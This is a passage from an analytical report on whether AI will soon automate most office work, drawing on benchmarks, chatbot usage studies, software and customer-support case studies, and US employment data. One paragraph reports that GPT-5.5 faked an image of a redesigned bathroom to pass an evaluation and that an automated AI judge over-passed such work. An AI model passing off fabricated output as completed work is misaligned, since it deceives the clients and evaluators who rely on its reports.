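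No model passed any task in the trial, but this result makes AI look less capable than it is. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once AI masters them, it will always contain only tasks that AI has not mastered. The trial is good evidence of what AI still cannot do at Epoch AI, but it does not measure what share of the organization's tasks AI has taken over.

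AI also improved quickly during the autumn. Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent in the October report, and its successor scored 17 points higher in November. In February, a researcher at the organization tried to automate three of his own tasks, and AI failed all three. He had deliberately chosen difficult tasks and spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, according to Epoch AI.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, judged Fable 5.2 more favorably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done with a computer. This definition is close to Suleyman's first sentence in February, and Mollick thinks the model almost meets it. He adds that most jobs also include work outside the definition.

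His first example was a request to create the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and the model made a video in one attempt. Thousands of different results could have satisfied that request. Epoch AI's designers wanted a chart in the organization's own style, and Fable 5.1 gave them a cluttered one. Most office work is more like the chart request, because a client or manager already has something fairly specific in mind.

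### Gradual progress or sudden jumps

MIT FutureTech, a research lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a much wider range of work in 2026. Its researchers took tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and wrote several workplace-style requests for each. They gave the requests to more than 40 AI models, according to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026). People who worked in the relevant fields then judged whether they could use the results without editing. MIT Sloan reports more than 60,000 evaluations of over 6,000 text-based tasks.

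The evaluators judged the work at several levels of quality. AI completed 60 percent of the text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" level but only 26 percent at a superior one, according to Briefly's *New MIT jobs report*. Clients who pay for a lawyer or an accountant usually expect better than minimally sufficient work.

The researchers also asked whether AI progress comes as what they call a "crashing wave", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a group of tasks it had been bad at, or a "rising tide", in which it improves at many tasks together. They found progress looked much more like a rising tide, according to MIT IDE, the university's research initiative on the digital economy. They projected that by 2029 AI would succeed at most of the tasks 80 to 95 percent of the time, again at the minimally sufficient level, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT jobs report* (2026).

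News reports treated the finding as reassuring, because gradual change gives workers time to adapt. It also matters for Suleyman's prediction, because how many tasks firms can automate depends on how AI's failures are distributed. If AI succeeds 60 percent of the time overall, crashing waves might mean that it does 60 percent of tasks almost perfectly and fails at the rest, so firms could hand over the first group entirely. With a rising tide, it might do nearly every task correctly only about 60 percent of the time, and firms could not hand over any of them.

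With a rising tide, full automation therefore comes later than the average test score suggests. But office work could then change abruptly, even if scores improve steadily, because AI would become reliable enough at many tasks at about the same time.

The projection is also for 2029, well after Suleyman's deadline. A critical commentary on the study, *Rising Tides*, stresses the researchers' own warning that near-perfect performance on most text-based tasks may be years away. The researchers were especially doubtful about work that cannot tolerate errors, which would include much of law and accounting.

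### The slowdown among software developers

When Fortune revived Suleyman's prediction in May, it cited a 2025 study by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, as evidence against the prediction. The study found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, but that result was already out of date when Fortune cited it.

METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they had known for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected to save time. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

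METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

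METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the least likely to be included in the data.

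*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated an overall time saving of 6 percent, and 25 percent for the developer who gained the most. It could not include tasks that developers never submitted.

Neither experiment directly tests the tasks claim, because both measured people working with AI rather than AI working alone. A developer could be slower with AI on a difficult change to familiar code even if AI could do a simpler task alone. The first study's more lasting finding is that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers to estimate it.

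### What the tests leave out

Every test starts with a task, and in many jobs finding the task is the hard part. A client may ask her accountant why her business is short of cash. The accountant looks through the books, notices that one large customer has stopped paying, and suggests chasing the debt. A test would probably begin with a request to list the unpaid invoices, after most of the thinking had been done.

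GDPval supplies the full context in each request. When Patwardhan and colleagues left some of it out, the models did worse. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to people, on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects with direct client contact. In AA-Briefcase and Epoch AI's trial, models have to find more of the context themselves, which may be one reason they do so badly.

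These omissions mostly make AI look better than it would be in an office, but the tests can also make it look worse. They usually give a model each task without examples of how the firm handled earlier ones. A firm that wants to automate one monthly report can spend weeks adjusting the instructions and adding past examples. Epoch AI's charts suggest that narrow, repeated tasks like this are the first to be fully automated.

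None of the test scores include liability. No one faces consequences when a grader rejects an AI-written contract, but if a real contract turns out to be defective, the law firm is responsible and the client may sue. Even if a model made fewer mistakes than a lawyer, it would still be unclear who should pay for the remaining ones.

### Average quality and reliability

AI reaches human-level quality when its typical work is as good as a person's. To replace the person, it also has to be reliable, meaning that its bad results are so rare or so minor that nobody needs to check for them. A model can reach human-level quality and still be far from reliable. If its errors are independent, a model that gets a task right nine times in ten will get it right five times in a row only 59 percent of the time.

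The data company Toloka runs each of its business tasks five times and counts a task as solved only if all five runs succeed. Fable 5 scored highest, at 57.8 percent. By contrast, its successor Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 business jobs in a test by the analyst firm Signal65. It completed all 160 jobs that used well-organized data, and all four failures were among the 120 that used data as companies actually keep it.

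Signal65's result is the best evidence here that AI can already do some office work almost without error. It also suggests that an accountant's value may lie partly in handling clients' messy records. A failure rate of one in 30 on such records would be tolerable for sorting receipts, but not for filing tax returns without review.

Whether a firm can stop checking AI drafts depends on the cost of checks and errors. In an invented example, an accounting firm produces 100 client reports a month, each of which takes a person an hour to write. Checking an AI draft takes 15 minutes, rewriting a bad one takes an hour, and an hour of work costs $60. The example assumes that the checker catches every error.

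| AI drafts that are right | Hours of human work, with every draft checked | Checking is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | $210 |
| 99% | 26 | $1,560 |
| 99.9% | 25.1 | $15,060 |

Even the worst of these models cuts the firm's work from 100 hours to 35, which could be enough to threaten jobs, although no report is fully automated. Improving the model from 90 to 99.9 percent saves only about ten more hours. The firm can eliminate the remaining 25 hours only if it stops checking the reports, and it should keep checking even at 99.9 percent if one bad report could lose it a client worth $20,000 a year.

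AI could reduce the need for accountants well before it fulfills Suleyman's prediction as he worded it. The hours saved depend mostly on the average quality of the AI's work and how quickly a person can check it. Whether work can be "fully automated" depends on rare errors, which tests with a few hundred tasks are too small to measure. A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 would usually complete 280 tasks without a failure, but so would many models with twice that rate.

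Firms could avoid the problem by having a second AI system do the checking, but results so far are discouraging. In Epoch AI's trial, models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. When the judge graded GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9 percent of the projects, nearly three times as many as the evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture looked good, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model it was supposed to show.

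## How AI is used at work, and what followed in software and customer support

Researchers have studied large samples of real chatbot conversations to find out which tasks people give AI, rather than how well it does on tasks prepared for a test. These conversations show that people use AI for some of the work in most office occupations, but they cannot show that it has fully automated a task or replaced a worker. Software engineering and customer support offer better evidence of whether it does, because AI already does much of the work in both. In the spring of 2026, companies were still advertising plenty of jobs for engineers, but Salesforce had cut its support staff by almost half.

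### Exposure scores before chatbots

Researchers were estimating how much work machines could take over long before chatbots existed, and their estimates depended heavily on whether they assessed occupations or tasks. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, rated whole occupations and put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that individual workers did and found that about 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

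For example, suppose software could do 75 percent of the average bookkeeper's tasks, and a job counts as high-risk if software could do more than 70 percent of its tasks. Rating the occupation as a whole would put all 100 bookkeepers in a town at high risk. But suppose 30 of them only process records, and software could do all of their tasks, while the other 70 also deal with clients, and software could do about 64 percent of theirs. The average is still 75 percent, but only 30 jobs are at high risk.

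Both estimates are now out of date because neither covered AI that can draft a contract. But one was five times as large as the other for the same technology, which is still a good reason to be cautious about any figure for "jobs at risk".

### Microsoft's study of Copilot conversations

Suleyman's own company has published a detailed study of how people use AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed about 200,000 anonymized conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" in four steps:

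1. An AI model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. It did this separately for what the user wanted to achieve and for what Copilot did.
2. The researchers counted an activity only if it made up at least 0.05 percent of use.
3. For each of these activities, they estimated how often Copilot completed the user's task, and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
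4. They multiplied these two rates by the activity's importance in the occupation, and added up the results.

Suppose an accountant's work consists of three activities, with these invented figures:

| Activity | Importance | Tasks completed | Moderate part or more | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing reports | 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Explaining tax rules | 0.3 | 90% | 60% | 0.16 |
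| Counting stock in a warehouse | 0.2 | Too rare to count | – | 0 |

Her score would be 0.36, but this does not mean that AI could do 36 percent of her job. A different cutoff in the second step would change every score, so Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using them mainly to compare occupations. Suleyman's four professions rank below software and customer support:

| Group of occupations | Score |
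|---|---|
| Media and communication workers (the highest) | 0.38 |
| Information and record clerks, including customer service representatives | 0.33 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Business operations specialists, including project management specialists | 0.24 |
| Financial specialists, including accountants | 0.23 |
| Advertising, marketing, public relations and sales managers | 0.18 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |

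The researchers did not know what the users did for a living or whether they were at work. Historians had the second-highest score of any occupation, probably because many people ask chatbots about the past, not because historians use Copilot heavily.

In July 2025, Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025) presented the 40 highest-scoring jobs as endangered. The article said the score measured how often people in each profession used AI, which the researchers could not measure. Fox 29's *Study reveals jobs most, least likely to be taken by AI* (2025) and Red Hot Cyber's *Microsoft lists 40 jobs that will disappear thanks to AI* (2025) soon followed. All three outlets turned a score for tasks into a forecast about jobs, and others did the same with Suleyman's prediction seven months later.

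On 29 July, Windows Central added a statement from Kiran Tomlinson that the study showed where AI might change work, "not take away or replace jobs", but kept "eliminate" in the headline. In August the researchers published a longer reply, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, which says that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that the paper had warned against using it that way. They have since changed the paper's subtitle from "Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI" to "Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations". Fortune still ran the list again in April 2026, along with Tomlinson's statement.

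Gizmodo was skeptical of the statement, noting that Microsoft would naturally want to play down how disruptive its technology could be. That is a fair point about the company, but the researchers are right about their own study, because their data don't cover hiring or dismissals. In the current version of the paper, they say it would be "a mistake" to conclude that occupations in which AI performs many activities will lose jobs, because job losses depend on business decisions that are hard to predict.

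### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is a similar record of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude or uses it to check something or learn.

For its January report, Anthropic (2026) studied conversations from November 2025. Augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service. Automation was much more common among companies that build Claude into their own software. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that by February augmentation had risen slightly on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in companies' software. One would not expect either change if full automation were spreading quickly, but three months is a short time and the mix of users had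 changed.

The split also depends on the product. In a 2025 analysis of coding, Anthropic classed 79 percent of conversations in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, as automation, compared with 49 percent on Claude.ai.

By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of occupations. The figure had been 36 percent in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), but it barely changed between November and February. The count is cumulative, so it includes every task that has ever appeared, even if few people in the occupation use Claude for it. A quarter of tasks is also well short of the "most" in Suleyman's prediction.

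In the June report, Anthropic (2026) gave no new overall split but added a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, which is close to Suleyman's prediction and its deadline. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time. So at least about a quarter expected AI to become capable of most of their work but didn't think they were likely to lose their jobs.

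About 30 percent of these users had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, so they were not typical workers. They were more worried about others than about themselves. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

### What a log of conversations cannot show

Anthropic's definition of automation is much looser than Suleyman's "fully automated". If someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic counts the conversation as automation, even though the user read and judged the first version.

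The log also doesn't show what happens after the conversation ends. A lawyer might send Claude's draft to a client without reading it, spend an hour rewriting it, or throw it away, and the log could look the same in all three cases. Anthropic estimates whether conversations succeed, but it relies on Claude's own assessment.

A log also leaves out work that people do without AI. Suppose a group of accounting firms produces 10,000 reports a month and has AI write 1,000 of them without human help. Every report in the log would be fully automated, but people would still write 90 percent of the firms' reports.

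It is also unclear whose work AI is doing. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Preparing a tax return is an accountant's task, but many of these users were probably filling in their own returns. Some may have stopped paying an accountant, and others may never have had one.

These problems can make AI's role look smaller as well as larger. If a company builds AI into its billing system, the work may never appear as a chat, and Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use its models. Workers may also hide what they have automated. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of interviews that Anthropic conducted at 58 American companies, describes an executive whose staff would not say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend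 the ten hours a week walking their dogs. In that case, AI has reduced the hours people work without their employer knowing, and the number of jobs stays the same.

To find out whether AI has replaced workers at a firm, researchers need to know how many people the firm employed before and after it adopted AI, what those people did, and whether the firm would have cut the jobs anyway.

### Software engineering

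In February, Suleyman cited software engineering as a profession that AI had already changed. Some of the most advanced software teams have gone further than he described. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Casey Newton in May that AI had written all of the product's code for more than six months (Platformer, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*). Cherny had also asked a couple of hundred startup founders and staff how much of their code Claude Code wrote. About half raised their hands to say it wrote all of their code, and only one person said that AI wrote none.

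An audience at Y Combinator, which funds new startups, is hardly typical of the industry. Cherny says AI has solved the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple programs, but still makes mistakes in the large, complicated ones that many of Anthropic's customers have. A broader measure comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anthropic found that the share of projects there with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. This measures how quickly agents are spreading, but not how much of the code they write.

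In May, openings for engineers were at their highest level in three years, according to Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*. They should have fallen if automating an occupation's main task quickly eliminated its jobs. Amazon planned to hire about as many software engineering interns as in recent years. However, technology companies had announced nearly 46,000 layoffs in March, and more of their executives were naming AI as a reason. Openings also don't measure how many engineers companies employ, so a company could advertise for ten experienced engineers while quietly letting a larger number of junior positions lapse.

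Anthropic's hiring suggests that beginners are at greater risk. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's economists, reports that junior staff now make up a smaller share of its technical hires. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, entry-level positions fell from nearly 30 percent of technical hires to 9 percent after March 2025, and from about 21 to 14 percent of headcount. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

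The share of hires who are entry-level can fall while their number rises. If a company hired 100 technical staff one year and 400 the next, a fall from 30 to 9 percent would take its entry-level hires from 30 to 36. Researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned Anthropic's motives, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and its report also served as an advertisement for its agents. But the change matches what other employers describe. Clara Shih, a former executive at Meta, told Newton that she had taken down entry-level job postings there because AI agents had made them unnecessary.

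Newton cites a Reuters report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had planned to cut as much as 60 percent of the company in 2026 because of AI, and that the plan failed partly because the agents performed badly. In a post quoted by Angelo (2026), Box's Aaron Levie wrote that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are too far from the last part of the work, which someone still has to do. That distance could help explain both Zuckerberg's plan and Suleyman's forecasts about lawyers.

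Engineers' daily work has changed more clearly than their numbers have. Cherny used to spend about half his time typing code and the rest talking to users, planning and debugging. Now he types none, while his team's manager, product manager and designer all produce code with AI. He expects the title "software engineer" to start disappearing by the end of 2026, but thinks a hundred times as many people will eventually build software. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported getting more done and taking on tasks they had neglected. Some worried about losing the technical skill they needed to supervise the AI.

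Supervising AI agents has become a large part of the work. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Employees spent about 22 percent of their time managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

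These figures give a rough idea of how much labor AI saves. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. AI now does all the coding, but managing it takes 22 percent of her time. Her 20 hours of other work make up the remaining 78 percent, so the same output takes her about 26 hours. In the worked example on accountants, this corresponds to a *k* of about 0.64, close to the two-thirds that Narayanan's estimate implied. Fully automating coding, the task most people associate with her occupation, would therefore save about a third of her hours. The calculation combines Cherny's estimate of his own week with an average for a whole company, so it is only an illustration.

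Whether companies then need fewer engineers depends on how much more software they want. Cherny expects some to need fewer and others many more, and says his own team is short of good engineers. Levie makes a similar argument about office work in general. Before visiting a city, he had an AI agent list its largest companies and find their technology chiefs, which took up to half an hour. He then spent two hours emailing them, which he would not have done without the list.

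### Customer support

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is the best-known example of a company cutting support jobs because of AI. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said its AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, or by about 44 percent, as Newton recalls in Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*. Salesforce also sells these agents to other companies, so Benioff has a reason to credit them, and the figure does not show how many of the 4,000 people moved to other jobs at Salesforce.

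Even if AI explains the whole reduction, it may not have automated most of the work. If customers ask as many questions as before and the remaining staff work the same hours, each question still takes, on average, about 56 percent as much staff time as it used to. So an employer can cut nearly half of its jobs in an occupation while people still do more than half of the work.

Demand probably explains much of the difference between customer support and software. When software gets cheaper to make, companies want more of it. But a customer with a billing problem wants it solved once, however little the answer costs, and the company would prefer that she had no problem at all. In the worked example, this means an elasticity of demand close to zero, so any saving in labor directly reduces the number of jobs. Better service could attract some extra questions, but probably not enough to keep everyone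 employed.

Support work is also easy to hand over to AI, because much of it is short exchanges about a limited set of problems, and a customer who gets a bad answer can ask for a person. In its March report, Anthropic described automated help with payments and billing as a common use of Claude in companies' software.

Some companies have cut customer support too far. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 support jobs after introducing an AI voice system, but it reversed the decision the next month after the employees' union challenged it. These cases show that managers can overestimate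 what AI will save them, but support jobs may still be at risk, because Klarna kept its assistant and AI has improved a great deal since then.

Job cuts can also be missing from a company's own staff numbers. Nine of the 58 companies in the Anthropic interviews had reduced their outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer support and legal work, according to Huxiu. The people who lose this work are employed by contractors, often in another country, so the company that adopted AI can make these cuts without dismissing any of its own employees.

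In June, Suleyman reassured people that automation would free them for work that needs judgment. The most direct evidence on this comes from Clara Shih, who once made the same promise. Before joining Meta, she ran Salesforce's AI business and led the launch of the agents that Benioff credits. She told Newton she had believed that AI would take over rote work and leave support staff free to solve complex problems and build relationships. "I think that has been a little true, but primarily not been true," she said.

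Shih gave no figures, and she now runs a nonprofit for young workers whose purpose depends on AI threatening their careers. But she was describing how her own product failed to deliver on its promise, which makes her more credible on this point than an executive who is still selling one. She thinks AI directly replaces workers in customer service, while software engineers really do move on to more demanding work.

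### Lessons for law, accounting and marketing

Law, accounting and marketing each include some work that resembles customer support and some that resembles software engineering. Answering a client's routine question about an invoice is close to support, while designing a new tax strategy is closer to engineering because a client might buy more of it if it were cheaper. Exposure scores do not show which kind makes up most of the work. Microsoft's researchers gave lawyers a fairly low score, but a tool from Shih's organization rates the legal field's automation risk as very high, even though the field has many open positions.

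The clearest parallel is in junior work. Shih estimates that about one in five corporate roles consists of preparing something for a colleague, such as a legal brief or a slide deck, and thinks the colleague will increasingly find it quicker to ask AI. This has begun at some of the companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that one of them decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query databases themselves. Another cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. Law firms and marketing departments do a lot of similar checking.

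Law firms also need to train the people who will later supervise the AI. Huxiu reports that AI now drafts some legal documents, and that junior lawyers review these drafts with senior ones to develop their judgment. This keeps junior lawyers involved, but firms may need fewer of them if AI writes the first drafts.

Mistakes are a bigger obstacle in these professions than in coding or support, a point Patel made in June about law and coding. In support, a customer usually notices an unhelpful answer, but an error in a contract or a set of accounts can stay hidden for years. According to Huxiu, the chief investment officer at one company Anthropic interviewed found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Whoever passed it on had presumably missed the problem. Errors matter less in marketing because a company can test several advertisements and drop the bad ones, so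 firms may automate marketing copy sooner than tax returns.

Levie believes the remaining work will protect all of these professions. He says people who produce a document with AI think they have replaced the lawyer or accountant, when they have done only the first 80 percent of the job and all the value is in the last 20 percent. He may be right about the value, but that does not protect the number of jobs. If the last 20 percent also takes 20 percent of the hours, *k* is 0.2, and at an elasticity of 0.5 employment would fall by 55 percent. Lawyers and accountants would keep their jobs only if clients bought far more of their work, as companies seem to have done with software.

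Neither case is much help in predicting how quickly this could happen. Engineers adopted AI early, they often choose their own tools, and many work for the companies that build AI. Cherny points out that tractors did not outnumber horses on American farms until about 70 years after the tractor was invented, partly because early models were expensive and suited only some crops. He thinks AI is going through the same stages much faster. But he also says the companies gaining the most are those that have reorganized all their work around it, and few law or accounting firms could do that by August 2027.

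## Employment data and employer surveys

The number of white-collar jobs in the United States has fallen by about 2 percent since early 2023, a much slower decline than the jobs claim implies. Young people are also finding it harder to get a first job in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to either change.

The wider labor market was weak at the end of 2026 but far from collapsing. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the 90,000 that forecasters had expected, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

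### White-collar employment since 2023

The broadest recent figures come from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. For most of those white-collar jobs to disappear by August 2027, employers would have to cut about 16 million in less than nine months, or nearly 2 million a month.

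Official statistics cannot yet reliably show how employment has changed in the four professions Suleyman named. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff in a yearly survey of employers, but it pools three years of answers, so changes since February 2026 would barely affect the totals. Its monthly survey of households is more up to date, but includes too few people in any one profession to reveal a change of a few percent.

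Monthly figures by industry are the closest substitute. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, groups finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services (which include law, accounting and consulting firms). Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9 percent by early 2026, although their output kept growing, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

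OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as that peak. The timing counts against AI as the original cause, because hardly any firm could have reorganized its work around a chatbot within weeks. Something else must have stopped the growth at first, even if AI has since helped keep employment down.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The November report's best-known figure is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The researchers extended the growth of 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by less than half that difference since 2023, so most of the "missing" jobs never existed.

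The result depends heavily on which years the projection starts from. In Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the estimate is twice as large:

| Past growth extended to 2026 | Jobs included | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | White-collar jobs, as defined in the November report | 1.5 million |
| 2010–2019 | Levanon's group of industries | 2.3 million |
| 2015–2019 | Levanon's group of industries | 3 million |

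The two estimates for Levanon's industries in early 2026 differ by 700,000. Office employment did well from 2015 to 2019, while the period from 2005 includes the financial crisis, which lowers the average. Neither period is clearly the right one to use.

Irwin and Brown report that, according to the researchers, two other possible causes were higher interest rates and companies shedding workers they had hired in the rush after the pandemic. Levanon rejects overhiring as the main explanation because total employment in the industries he examined had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022. Most of his 3 million gap is in professional and business services. The information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of it.

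His argument that the gap would have narrowed by now if its causes were temporary is weaker. His projection rises by 1.9 percent a year, so the gap grows by about 700,000 jobs in any year that employment stays flat, whatever the reason. He also notes that growth stayed steady while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates before the pandemic, but rates rose more than twice as much in 2022 and 2023.

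Productivity could help distinguish between the explanations, because firms that automate work should produce more with the same staff. Levanon sees this happening in his industries. Economists at RBC, a Canadian bank, consider it too early to blame AI for a lasting break. If AI were the cause, they would expect economy-wide productivity to grow by more than 3 percent a year, as it did when computers and the internet spread, and they had not seen that.

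### How jobs disappear without layoffs

The November report concluded that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". An accounting firm can shrink this way without dismissing anyone. If it has 20 junior accountants and normally loses five and hires five each year, a year without hiring would leave it with 15.

| | Juniors who leave | Juniors who join | Juniors at the end of the year |
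|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The firm stops replacing everyone | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Fewer juniors leave | 2 | 2 | 20 |

If the firm stops replacing everyone who leaves, three jobs disappear without any dismissals, so no layoff count will include them. The three graduates who would have got those jobs lose out without knowing it.

A firm's hiring can also fall by 60 percent because fewer juniors leave, in which case it still has as many accountants as before. A drop in hiring alone therefore does not show that jobs are disappearing. In a weak economy people hold on to their jobs, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers whether or not employers use AI.

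This way of cutting jobs is also too slow for the jobs claim. If a quarter of the juniors leave each year and the firm hires nobody, it will still have about 13 of the 20 after 18 months. Firms could eliminate most office jobs by August 2027 only through layoffs too large to overlook.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by exposure to GPT-4.

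The sample showed no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent in the whole sample. Both figures are higher than the national ones, partly because the sample leaves out firms that closed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the three less exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The researchers report a 19 percent gap, meaning that employment in the most exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

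The gap is large for young people but small relative to the whole workforce. Out of every 1,000 employees in the sample, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25, and about 57 percent of those were in the two most exposed groups. If the number of young workers in those two groups had grown as fast as that of their less exposed peers, there would be about 12 more of them. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would have reduced employment in the sample by little more than 1 percent.

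Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and that this decline was at least as large as among young people in less exposed occupations. The difference between the groups was in hiring. Fewer departures alone can't explain the drop in hiring in exposed occupations, because the number of young people employed there also fell.

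The researchers then tested other explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed groups among occupations that were alike in some other respect. They used firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed group, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
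| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the shortfall, which also kept growing long after rates peaked. Overhiring after the pandemic does not explain it well either. The pattern remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their usual position relative to others by November 2022.

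Education is the harder problem because it accounts for about half of the shortfall. After adjusting for all three factors, the remaining shortfall is 8 points, but the true figure could be zero. Employers may need fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But the occupations that employ graduates are largely the ones AI can help with, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

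A general hiring slowdown could also hit these occupations hardest, because many people enter them straight from college at 22 or later and need openings then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests the slowdown is not the whole explanation.

Their best evidence for AI's role comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. They used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to it from those in which they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. Anthropic defines automation loosely, as described earlier, but interest rates are unlikely to have produced this pattern.

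Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect on employment. The employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and it had already widened at times before ChatGPT. Multiplying the 19 percent by the number of young office workers would therefore not give the number of jobs lost to AI.

### Other evidence on young workers

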